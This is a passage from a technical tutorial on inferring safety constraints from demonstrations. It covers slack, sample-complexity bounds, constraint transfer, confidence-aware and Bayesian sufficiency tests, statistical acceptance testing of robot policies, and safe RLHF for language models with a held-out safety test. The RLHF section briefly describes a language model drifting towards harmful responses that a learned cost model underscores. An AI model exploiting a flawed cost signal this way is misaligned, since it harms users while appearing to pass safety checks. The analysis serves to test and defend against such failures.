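A margin is useful only if some policy can meet the tightened limit. The Slater constant ζ is the difference between the original limit and the cost of the safest policy. Planning with a margin m lowers the limit by m, and the safest policy's predicted cost may be too high by as much as m, so the planner is certain to find a policy only if ζ ≥ 2m. In the example, ζ must be at least 1.56. Waiting in the charging bay has zero cost, so ζ is 4.

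Slack also determines how much reward the robot gives up. Suppose it follows the best safe policy in most episodes and the safest policy in a fraction α of them. The mixture's true cost is at most ξ − αζ, and its predicted cost is at most ξ − αζ + m. It therefore meets the tightened limit when α = 2m/ζ, provided both policies respect the cap on C. In the example, α = 0.39, so in the worst case the robot waits in the bay in 39% of episodes. With a slack of 2, that would rise to 78%.

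A hard constraint has no slack, so tightening the limit would rule out every policy. The designer has to rely on something else, such as the closure or pruning with a complete list of successors.

If there are several limits, one policy must have slack in all of them at once, so two policies that each satisfy a different limit comfortably may not be enough. The Slater constant in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) is the largest value, over all policies, of a policy's smallest slack across the limits.

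### How many samples constrained planning takes

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determine how the amount of data needed depends on slack and horizon when the costs are known and only the transitions must be learned. The learner may query a simulator at any state-action pair. The learned policy's expected reward must come within ε of the best safe policy's. The policy may exceed the limit by ε under *relaxed feasibility*, but not at all under *strict feasibility*.

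Their algorithm first estimates the transition probabilities from an equal number of samples of each state-action pair. It then loosens the limit slightly in the relaxed case or tightens it in the strict case, and adds a penalty for cost. In each round, it finds the best policy under the current penalty, ignoring the limit, then raises the penalty if the policy's cost is above the limit or lowers it if the cost is below. The final policy is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. The robot picks one at random before each episode, so the limit holds for the average over episodes, although some policies may exceed it.

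Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, extend the approach to large or infinite state spaces. They assume that the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in d known features. The sufficient numbers of samples, leaving out constants and logarithms, are:

| Requirement | Finite states and actions | Linear in d features |
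|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | d² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Strict | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | d² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²ζ²) |

The relaxed count in the first column is the same as for planning without any constraint. The strict count is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). By the mixture argument, a margin m can reduce the total reward, which may be as large as 1/(1 − γ), by up to a fraction 2m/ζ. To lose no more than ε, the learner needs a margin proportional to ε(1 − γ)ζ. Estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so making it smaller by a factor of (1 − γ)ζ takes 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²) times as many samples.

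How much more data strict feasibility requires therefore depends on both slack and horizon:

| Slack ζ | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 times | 625 times |
| 1 | 400 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.25 | 6,400 times | 160,000 times |

Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for the strict case, so no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. The growth occurs because an error of ε(1 − γ)ζ in a policy's estimated cost can make the best policy look unsafe, and rejecting it may lose ε in reward. The algorithm needs to know the slack, but the learner can use additional samples to estimate it to within a factor of two.

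No matching lower bound exists yet for the linear case, and Liu, Yang and Vaswani suspect that one factor of 1/(1 − γ) in their counts is unnecessary. Their method needs data from only about d well-chosen state-action pairs. In an environment with 50,000 pairs and γ = 0.95, ignoring constants, its count is lower than the count for finite environments if there are fewer than about 50 features.

The same pattern appears in other settings. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies an agent that explores without a simulator, in episodes of H steps. The sample complexity is |S||A|H³/ε² in the relaxed case and |S||A|H⁵/(ε²ζ²) in the strict case. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which applies the constraint to a long-run average, also tightens the limit by εζ/32 to achieve strict feasibility.

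These counts measure the data needed to learn how the environment responds once the costs are known, not the number of demonstrations. They assume that the learner can collect data anywhere. If the transitions also have to come from the operators' recordings, poor coverage raises the counts further.

### When the reward changes

A robot may also use an inferred constraint in a new job or a new building. Yue and colleagues cover this case in their comparison of constraint inference and reward correction. They call the place where the demonstrations come from the source environment and the new place the target environment.

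One example is a floor two columns wide and five rows high. The robot starts at the bottom left and earns 10 for reaching the top left. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden, and γ = 0.7. From the cell just below it, driving straight on would be worth 0.7² × 10 = 4.9, and going around by the right-hand column is worth 0.7⁴ × 10 = 2.4. The operator goes around. A correction of −3 for the forbidden cell explains this, because it lowers the value of driving straight on to 1.9.

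In the target environment, the goal is worth 20, and moves from four of the cells go astray with probability 0.3. Driving straight on is now worth 9.8 − 3 = 6.8, while going around is worth only about 4.05, so the robot drives through the forbidden cell. The higher reward alone would be enough to cause this, since with unchanged dynamics the correction stops working once the goal is worth just over 12.

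A correction of −100 would also explain the demonstrations and would still work after much larger changes to the environment, but the learner has no reason to prefer it in the source environment. Yue and colleagues derive general conditions under which a correction fails. The change in rewards, transitions and expert behaviour must raise the value of a forbidden action, relative to each alternative, by more than the margin by which the correction had kept it below that alternative.

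Under a hard constraint, no reward can make up for entering the forbidden cell. Yue and colleagues prove that any feasible cost function, if estimated accurately enough, keeps the robot away from all state-action pairs that are tempting violations in both environments. A violation is tempting if it would bring more reward than the expert's behaviour. Every feasible cost function is positive for such a pair in the source environment, and a hard constraint forbids anything with a positive cost.

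The guarantee does not extend to violations that become advantageous only in the target environment. Driving over the charging cable in the top-left corner of the warehouse is one example. Suppose somebody puts a stack of boxes in column 2, row 9. A robot going from column 1, row 9 to column 2, row 10 now needs two moves through the corner but six around the boxes. The operators never had a reason to go through the corner, so a feasible cost function can give it zero cost, in which case the robot will drive over the cable.

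In experiments on four 7 × 7 grids, Yue and colleagues raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the share of random moves from 5% to 10%. The transferred corrections led to unsafe policies, but with the transferred cost functions, violations fell to zero and rewards approached the expert's. A test on a simulated two-legged robot, with slightly higher rewards and noisy observations, gave a similar result. The forbidden areas stayed the same in these tests, so they show the benefit of a hard constraint more than whether the method can find new violations.

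### When the dynamics change

With a limit above zero, an inferred cost function holds up better than a correction when the reward changes, but it can still become unsafe when the dynamics change. In one test with a small positive limit, corrections became unsafe once the goal reward rose from 1 to 1.6, while the inferred cost functions stayed safe up to 2, the highest reward tested.

Yue and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the dynamics change. A forbidden cell has a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8. (These figures omit discounting, which affects both sides equally.) In the source environment, moves always succeed and the operator avoids the cell, which is as consistent with an inferred cost of 0.85 as with the true cost. In the target environment, the move into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The predicted cost of trying it is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, which is within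 the limit, but the true cost is 0.9, which exceeds it.

The safety margin would prevent this mistake. If the designer knows that no cell costs more than 1, the inferred cost can be too low by at most 0.15. The plan enters the cell 0.9 times on average, so the margin is 0.135, which lowers the limit to 0.665, and the planner would reject the route. CoCoRL, which stayed within its limits in a similar test, avoids the mistake by keeping the plan inside the hull of the demonstrations.

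A transferred constraint can also be safe but too strict. Yue and colleagues therefore give a sufficient condition for it to remain nearly optimal, when the true costs are the same in both environments. The loss is at most a constant times

max{ D² sin²θ, ε₁/σ } / η.

Here D is the error in the inferred cost, ignoring differences that don't affect which policy is best. The angle θ measures how different the two sets of transition probabilities are and is zero if they are identical. The term ε₁ is the loss that the new reward would cause under the old dynamics, and σ and η are constants that depend on the environment. The loss is small if ε₁ is small and either the dynamics are similar or the inferred cost is accurate.

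The theorem's assumptions don't fit a hard constraint well. Policies receive a bonus of weight α for acting randomly, and every policy must visit each permitted state with at least some minimum frequency. The loss also compares rewards minus penalties, so the robot may still break the rule when the loss is small. The bound is also impractical because σ contains the factor e^(−2R/(α(1 − γ))), where R bounds the size of the reward. With R = α = 1 and γ = 0.95, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the bound is meaningful only if ε₁ is even smaller.

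### Constraints that depend on the demonstrator's brakes

Some inferred constraints depend on the demonstrator's machine as well as the forbidden area. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the failure set, where the harm has already happened, from the larger set of states where failure has become unavoidable. Control engineers call this larger set the backward reachable tube. The braking robot 1 metre from the block at 2 m/s was too close to stop, so it was in the tube but not yet in the failure set.

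Demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against entering the failure set from a rule against entering the tube. An expert who never fails can't enter the tube, because failure would follow, and one who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, which is part of it. Both rules therefore permit exactly the same policies and have the same best ones.

Qadri and colleagues also prove that an idealised constraint learner recovers the tube exactly. The learner compares the states the expert visits with those an unconstrained agent visits, and forbids the states that only the agent reaches. The proof assumes a perfect solver and an expert who acts randomly enough to visit every state outside the tube. Demonstrations from many tasks can together provide this coverage.

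In experiments by Qadri and colleagues, a simulated car had to avoid a circular obstacle. They inferred one constraint from about 200 demonstrations by a car with strong control over its speed and steering, and another from as many demonstrations by a car with weak control. The inferred constraints resembled the computed tubes, and the one for the less agile car was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the demonstrations rarely covered. For very agile machines, the tube is almost the same as the failure set, which may be why earlier researchers did not notice the difference.

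This matters when a robot uses a constraint inferred from demonstrations on a machine with better brakes. Suppose the operators' machine can brake at 2 m/s² and the robot at only 1 m/s². At speed v, the machine needs v²/4 metres to stop and the robot needs v²/2. If the inferred constraint equals the machine's tube, it forbids being closer than v²/4 metres to the block.

The robot approaches at 2 m/s and is 1.5 metres from the block. The inherited constraint allows this, because the operators' machine could stop within 1 metre. Even if the robot now brakes as hard as it can, it hits the block:

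| Distance to the block | Robot's speed | Distance required by the constraint | Distance the robot needs to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 1.0 m | 1.73 m/s | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
| 0.5 m | 1.41 m/s | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 0 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |

Every state passes the check until the robot reaches the edge of the forbidden set, half a metre before the block, and by then a collision has been unavoidable for some time.

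The inherited constraint is still usable if the robot plans ahead with a correct model of its own brakes. The block is part of the inherited set, so a robot that never enters that set can't hit the block. To stay out of it, the robot has to start braking at 2 metres, the same distance at which it would brake if it knew where the block was. The planner must look ahead the full two seconds the robot takes to stop. A filter that checks only the current state, or predicts the motion with the old machine's brakes, would allow the approach in the table.

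A robot with better brakes has the opposite problem. If it can brake at 4 m/s², it could safely come within half a metre of the block at 2 m/s, but the inherited constraint keeps it 1 metre away, which reduces performance somewhat but not safety.

Qadri and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that all of them forbid. The result should approach the failure set, which doesn't depend on any machine's brakes. Planning ahead would become more important, because the smaller forbidden set would give a robot with weak brakes even less warning. Errors in the individual constraints would also matter more, since the combined constraint would allow any state that even one of them wrongly allows.

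## Deciding whether the data suffice and testing the finished policy

A designer can use most of the counts so far to plan how much to record before she starts. Once she has some demonstrations, she can use them to decide whether she needs more. After the policy is finished, she can watch the robot drive and count its violations, which requires no assumption about the shape of the constraint.

### Asking for more demonstrations at a chosen confidence

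Confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a method by Subramanian and colleagues, returns a stricter constraint when data are scarce. It also includes a rule for when to collect more data, for which the user sets a confidence level λ, such as 90%, and a reward the policy must reach.

To assess a trajectory, a neural network compares it with every demonstration. Each comparison adds at most one point to each of two counts, one of evidence that the trajectory is permitted and one of evidence that it is forbidden. The two counts define a Beta distribution over the trajectory's feasibility, a number between 0 and 1 that Subramanian and colleagues describe as the fraction of people who would judge the trajectory safe. The method uses the 1 − λ quantile of this distribution as the constraint, so under the model the true feasibility is at least this high with probability λ.

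Suppose a trajectory is compared with ten demonstrations, and every comparison counts fully in its favour. The probability that its feasibility is below x is then x¹¹, so the 10% quantile is 0.1^(1/11), or 0.81. With 100 such comparisons it is 0.98. If the user asks for 99% confidence instead of 90%, the 1% quantile applies, which is 0.66 for ten comparisons. The same trajectory therefore looks less acceptable with fewer data or when the user wants more confidence.

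The rule for collecting data has three steps:

1. Learn a constraint at confidence λ from the current demonstrations.
2. Find the policy that earns the most reward under that constraint.
3. If the reward reaches the target, stop. Otherwise, record more demonstrations and start again.

This stopping rule works if too little data makes the constraint too strict, because the reward is then low and collection continues. But a constraint that wrongly allows a shortcut raises the reward. On the job from column 2, row 5 to column 9, row 5, a constraint that misses the forbidden block lets the robot arrive in 7 moves instead of 11. The policy then reaches its target reward early, and the rule ends collection while the robot still needs more data. The rule's safety therefore depends on how accurate the confidence level is.

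### What the experiments found

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots and two driving tasks based on recordings of German motorways, repeating each experiment 50 times. At 70% confidence, they expected fewer than 30% of trajectories to violate a constraint, and this held for four of the five robots. The exception was a pendulum that earns more reward on the forbidden side, and all the methods they compared did badly on that task.

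They also varied the number of demonstrations for a two-legged robot that must not walk too far backwards. At 80% confidence, violations eventually fell below 20% whether they used 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, while the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. The rule relies on this pattern. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90% reduced both violations and reward.

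The best balance between reward and violations came at 70–80% confidence. Even if those levels are accurate, they would allow a violation in 20–30% of trajectories, far more than the 5% limit in the warehouse examples. Confidence and violation rate also measure different things. If the learned constraint is strict enough in 70% of data sets and the policy obeys it perfectly, the average violation rate is at most 30%, but a robot whose constraint came from one of the other data sets may break the rule in every episode.

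### Why the quantile is not a proved bound

The confidence level is a probability under the Beta distribution that the network outputs. Training adjusts the network so that the demonstrations become likely when the quantile serves as the constraint. Because the likelihood depends on the distribution only through that quantile, a network that could output any Beta distribution could fit the same constraint at 70% and at 99% confidence by shifting the distribution upwards for the higher level. The limit of one point per comparison restricts this, since ten demonstrations can't produce a quantile above 0.81 at 90% confidence, but the restriction is much weaker when there are many demonstrations. Violations did fall at higher confidence levels in the experiments, but the training objective doesn't ensure that inferences made at 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time.

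Subramanian and colleagues also measured calibration on 500 simulated trajectories, half of which broke the rule. They grouped the trajectories by predicted feasibility and compared each group's predictions with the share actually permitted. On four of the five robots, the predictions were more accurate than those of an earlier method that also learns a distribution over constraints. This test checks the predicted probabilities on average, but it doesn't measure how often the constraint at a chosen confidence is too loose. They acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that a policy will obey the true constraint.

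### Bayesian tests of sufficiency

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible explanation of the expert's behaviour and updates these probabilities after every demonstration. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses this method to let a robot decide when it has seen enough demonstrations. The robot infers the expert's reward rather than a constraint.

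The robot draws many reward functions from its updated beliefs and calculates its current policy's loss under each. The loss is 0% for an optimal policy and 100% for one no better than random actions. The robot stops asking for demonstrations once it is α-confident that the loss is at most ε. A user who already has a safe but inefficient policy can instead require a specified improvement over it.

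Since the robot draws only a finite number of reward functions, it could underestimate the loss. The largest loss among n independent draws exceeds the 95% quantile with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which reaches 95% at n = 59. The draws take computing time but no further demonstrations.

In grids of 5 × 5 cells with four types of terrain, the calculated limits on the loss came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and they were correct in almost all cases. Each demonstration was a single cell and the best action there, so the count isn't comparable with a number of whole runs. Trinh and colleagues compare their test with two simpler rules: stop when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, or stop when it agrees with demonstrations held back from training. An operator who repeats one route can satisfy both rules without revealing anything about the rest of the floor. The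 Bayesian test would require more demonstrations because the robot would still be uncertain.

In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) also let the learner choose where the next demonstration starts. It picks the state where it expects to learn most about its own mistakes from watching the expert. They prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries until the policy's loss is at most ε with probability 1 − δ under the learner's beliefs. For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.95, ε = 1, δ = 0.05 and a fairly rational expert (β = 4), that bound is about 860 billion, so it shows that the process ends but doesn't help in planning how many demonstrations to collect. In their experiments on 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting cells, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached its target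 with ε = δ = 0.1 after about 50 queries.

A designer could apply the same idea to constraints by replacing lost reward with the probability of a violation. Qiu and colleagues already choose demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about a constraint, though without a proven rule for when to stop. Suppose, for example, that a learner considers only two explanations of the operator's corner-to-corner runs: the block is forbidden, or nothing is. A random shortest route misses the block with probability 0.105, so each run that avoids it divides the odds that nothing is forbidden by about 9.5. A learner that starts with even odds needs three such runs to bring the probability that nothing is forbidden below 1%. A learner that starts out 99% sure that nothing is forbidden needs five.

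A poor guess about the odds therefore adds only two runs here. But if the learner assigns a prohibition zero probability from the start, no number of demonstrations can change that. Bayesian confidence covers only the candidate rules the designer has included, weighted by her prior beliefs, so it is not a guarantee that holds whichever rule is true.

### Test runs judged by the true rule

Testing the inferred constraint on held-back demonstrations can't establish that it is safe, because a constraint that forbids nothing passes every such test. These tests can reveal wrongly forbidden cells, and the Good–Turing estimate can show how many new cells the next demonstration is likely to visit. Finding wrongly allowed cells requires watching what the robot itself does.

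Suppose the designer freezes the policy, draws n jobs independently from those the robot will do, and has a supervisor check each run against the true rule. If the robot breaks the rule in more than a fraction ε of jobs, the probability that all n runs are clean is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is at most δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − ε).

With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the result is 2.996/0.0513, or 58.4, so 59 clean runs are enough. The other counts follow in the same way:

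| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs, 95% confidence | Clean runs, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

For small ε, the number of test runs needed at 95% confidence is close to 3/ε. It doesn't depend on the number of states, the complexity of the constraint or the method that produced the policy. Imitating the operator on the 100-cell floor took up to 17,800 demonstrations to bring the average chance of a violation down to 5%, but checking the result takes 59 runs. The test can only be used to accept or reject a policy, not to produce a safe one.

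The supervisor has to recognise a violation when she sees one, but she doesn't have to be able to write the rule down. If she misses one violation in five, a violation rate of 5% looks like 4% to her, and the number of test runs needed rises from 59 to 74. Each run counts as one test, however many steps it has.

A policy needs a violation rate well below ε to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 1%, it passes the 59-run test only 55% of the time. The designer can make such a policy more likely to pass by allowing one violation in 93 runs or two in 124, which gives the same protection against rates above 5%. But she has to choose the test before she starts the runs. If she plans for 59 runs but extends the test to 93 if she sees one violation, a policy with a 5% violation rate passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

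If the limit is on expected total cost, the test must instead measure the average total cost across runs. In the warehouse example, where the limit is 4 and a run's total cost is between 0 and 20, Hoeffding's inequality gives 600 runs for a margin of 1 at 95% confidence. The policy passes if its measured average is at most 3.

These tests become impractical for very rare violations. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a violation. For limits that strict, the designer has to rely on an argument about the constraint, such as the closure, and on the assumptions behind that argument.

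### Trying several policies on the same test

Testing many policies makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, all with violation rates just above 5%, and tests each on a separate set of 59 jobs. Each passes with a probability of nearly 5%, so the probability that at least one passes is about 64%. If the team then deploys a policy because it passed, the test no longer gives 95% confidence that its violation rate is below 5%.

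If all 20 policies face the same 59 jobs, their results may be related, but the chance that any unsafe one passes is still at most 20δ. The team can therefore divide the allowed error by the number of policies. With δ = 0.05/20, the test for a 5% violation rate needs 117 clean runs instead of 59, and the test for a 1% rate needs 597 instead of 299. The number of runs only about doubles because it grows logarithmically with the number of policies.

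The correction fails if the designer sees which jobs went wrong and uses them to repair the policy. Suppose a robot breaks the rule on three of 59 jobs. The designer adds special instructions for those three, and the robot now passes all 59, but its violation rate on new jobs may be unchanged. She has in effect used the test jobs to choose from a huge number of possible policies, and dividing δ by two corrects for only two. She should treat the old jobs as training data and draw new ones for the next test.

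A designer who doesn't know how many attempts she will need can allot half of δ to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ.

### Calibrating a warning from sparse human feedback

Failed runs also show where a policy is likely to fail again. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches the policy, usually in simulation, and stops each run when it becomes unsafe. The method then draws a region around the states where the person stopped the robot, and the robot gives a warning whenever it enters this region.

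Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that determines how large the region has to be:

1. For each of the N stop states, measure the distance to the nearest other stop state.
2. Sort these distances and take number k, where k is (N + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up.
3. Use this distance as the radius of a ball around every stop state. The balls together form the region.

With 25 stops and ε = 0.2, the radius is the 21st smallest distance. The next failure will be the 26th draw from the same distribution, so its nearest-neighbour distance is equally likely to have any rank among the 26. The chance that it is one of the 21 smallest is 21/26, or 81%. Including the new state could only shorten the other distances, so a radius calculated without it is large enough. Feldman and colleagues also describe a version that accounts for the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms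 without affecting the guarantee.

The guarantee is that at least 80% of the same policy's future failures will fall inside the region, on average over the sets of 25 stops that the person might have recorded. The share may be lower for a particular set, and the guarantee has no δ that limits how often this happens. The percentage covers only the policy's failures, so the region may completely leave out a forbidden place that the policy never reaches.

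With N failures, the smallest possible miss rate ε is 1/(N + 1), so a 5% miss rate requires at least 19 failures and a 1% miss rate requires at least 99. If a policy fails in one run out of 100, it would take about 1,900 runs to produce 19 failures. The method is therefore most practical for policies that still fail often.

Feldman and colleagues tested the warning system on a simulated quadcopter that crashed into obstacles in 52% of its flights. With ε = 0.2, the guarantee is that at most 0.2 × 52%, or 10.4%, of flights reach an unsafe state without a warning. In a test of 50 flights that ended at the first warning, none crashed.

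Making the quadcopter avoid the region was less successful. It still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly near the corners of obstacles, which lay outside the region. The original guarantee no longer applies, because avoiding the region changes the policy so that it fails only in places the warning system doesn't cover. A better approach kept the original policy until its planned path entered the region, then steered the quadcopter towards an earlier safe flight. This reduced crashes to 14%, though without a proof.

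Under a theorem in the same work, when the distribution of failures changes, the warning system's miss rate rises by at most N(2d − d²)/(N + 1), where d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of failures). With N = 25 stops and d = 0.1, a miss rate of 5% could rise to 23%. The printed inequality is reversed, but the paper applies it as stated here.

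Feldman and colleagues also flew a modified policy on a real quadcopter 30 times, five times for each of six pairs of start and goal. The policy avoided some of the original unsafe behaviour. But even 30 flights without a failure, on independently drawn routes, would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

### A language model that has to pass before release

Researchers similarly separate learning from testing for language models, the programs that generate text in chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains these models to produce responses that people prefer. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test that the trained model must pass. Their method follows the Seldonian framework, a general design for algorithms that must keep the probability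 of returning an unsafe result below δ.

The method first learns what counts as harmful. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the more harmful one, and a cost model learns to give that response the higher score. A separate model learns helpfulness from other comparisons. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model to be as helpful as possible, while keeping its average cost plus a safety margin below a threshold τ.
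3. Generate responses to the test prompts and calculate an upper bound on the average cost that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. If the bound is within the threshold, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The margin in step 2 makes training deliberately conservative. During training, the algorithm checks the cost many times on the same data, which makes the cost look lower than it is, as repeated testing does for the robot. Chittepu and colleagues therefore use a margin several times as wide as a single check would need. If the algorithm returns no solution, the developer can continue with the original model.

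They applied the method to three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, with δ = 0.1. On the smallest, they repeated the whole procedure 30 times with 1,000 training examples. All 30 models passed, and none exceeded the cost limit on a larger held-out set. If the trials were independent, this result would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails less than 10% of the time. However, all 30 training sets were resampled from the same data.

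In another experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B with 72,000 examples, kept 4,000 for the safety test and compared the result with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that has no such test. In one trial per threshold, both methods met the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met it at −9 and −12. When another language model compared the harmlessness of the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts, it preferred the new method's for 46 and Safe RLHF's for 29, with 25 ties.

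### Learned cost and true harm

The test in step 3 limits only the average score that the learned cost model assigns, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this score matches actual harm. The 30 successful trials don't show that it does, because the same kind of score decided whether a trial had failed. If the cost model gives some type of harmful response a low score, training may lead the language model towards that type, just as a planner finds a shortcut that an inferred constraint wrongly allows.

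Even the threshold has no fixed meaning, because the cost model learns only from comparisons and adding 10 to every score would fit the data equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms, so their training doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

An average can also hide serious cases. If 90% of responses score −5 and 10% score +20, the average is −2.5 and the model passes at a threshold of zero. The upper bound relies on Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. This assumption is reasonable for 4,000 ordinary scores but less so if a few extreme scores matter most. Hoeffding's inequality avoids it if the scores have known limits, and its margin for 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1 is 1.7% of the range. The algorithm as printed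 also doesn't subtract τ from the scores before the test, so at a threshold of −12 it would accept a model with an average cost well above −12.

People have to judge the finished model's responses directly to certify true harm. If they find no harmful response among 299 independently drawn prompts, the rate of harmful responses, by their standard, is below 1% with 95% confidence. Their judgments on those prompts must not have been used to choose the model. To estimate an average harm score with fewer human judgments, the developer can combine them with the cost model's scores. She scores many responses with the cost model, has people judge a random subset on the same scale, and adds the average difference, human score minus model score, to the cost model's average. If the cost model is usually right, the differences vary little and a modest number of human judgments is enough. Errors in the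 cost model show up in the correction. The developer needs a bound for each of the two averages and has to divide δ between them.

### A test plan for the warehouse robot

Suppose the warehouse will accept a robot that enters a forbidden cell in at most 1% of its jobs, and wants at most a 5% chance of approving one that does so more often. The designer could proceed like this:

1. **Define the test before training.** A run is one complete job, drawn at random from the warehouse's list of orders. A violation is any entry into a cell that the floor supervisor considers off limits, however brief.
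2. **Record demonstrations until the robot is useful.** The designer stops when the Good–Turing estimate is low and the robot can finish 95% of a set of practice jobs.
3. **Practise on separate jobs.** She can repeat these as often as she likes and use every failure to improve the policy, because they don't count towards the certificate.
4. **Freeze the policy and test it on new jobs.** People leave the floor during the test, and the supervisor checks every run. One violation ends the attempt.
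5. **After a failure, revise the policy and draw new jobs.** The failed run becomes an unsafe example for the learner.

The number of clean runs rises with each attempt:

| Attempt | Allowed chance of approving an unsafe policy | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 368 |
| Second | 1.25% | 437 |
| Third | 0.625% | 505 |

Suppose the first policy cuts a corner of the block on its 112th job. The designer stops the test, adds the run to the training data and returns to the practice jobs. Her second policy completes 437 new jobs without a violation, so the warehouse approves it. She can state that the whole procedure, however many attempts it might have taken, had at most a 5% chance of approving a policy with a violation rate above 1%. If the supervisor misses one violation in ten, the 1% threshold rises to 1.1%.

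The second policy probably had a true violation rate far below 1%. A policy with a 0.1% rate passes the 437-run test 65% of the time, and one with a 0.01% rate passes 96% of the time. The designer should therefore continue practice until violations are very rare, to avoid wasting test runs.

The charging cable in the top-left corner needs a separate test. If only one job in 1,000 leads past that corner, there is a 65% chance that 437 random jobs include none that do. The designer can instead draw 90 jobs at random from those that lead past the corner. If all 90 are clean, the designer can be 99% confident that the robot drives over the cable in less than 5% of such jobs. Since these are 0.1% of all jobs, the cable accounts for violations in less than 0.005% of the total. Reaching the same bound with the same confidence from randomly chosen jobs would take about 92,000 clean runs. The separate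 test adds one percentage point to the total chance of error, and the designer can run it only because somebody knew about the cable.

The approval applies to this policy, this floor and this mix of jobs, so a new shelf layout or a robot with weaker brakes requires another test. If no policy passes, the robot drives only through cells that the operators have recorded, or it stays parked.
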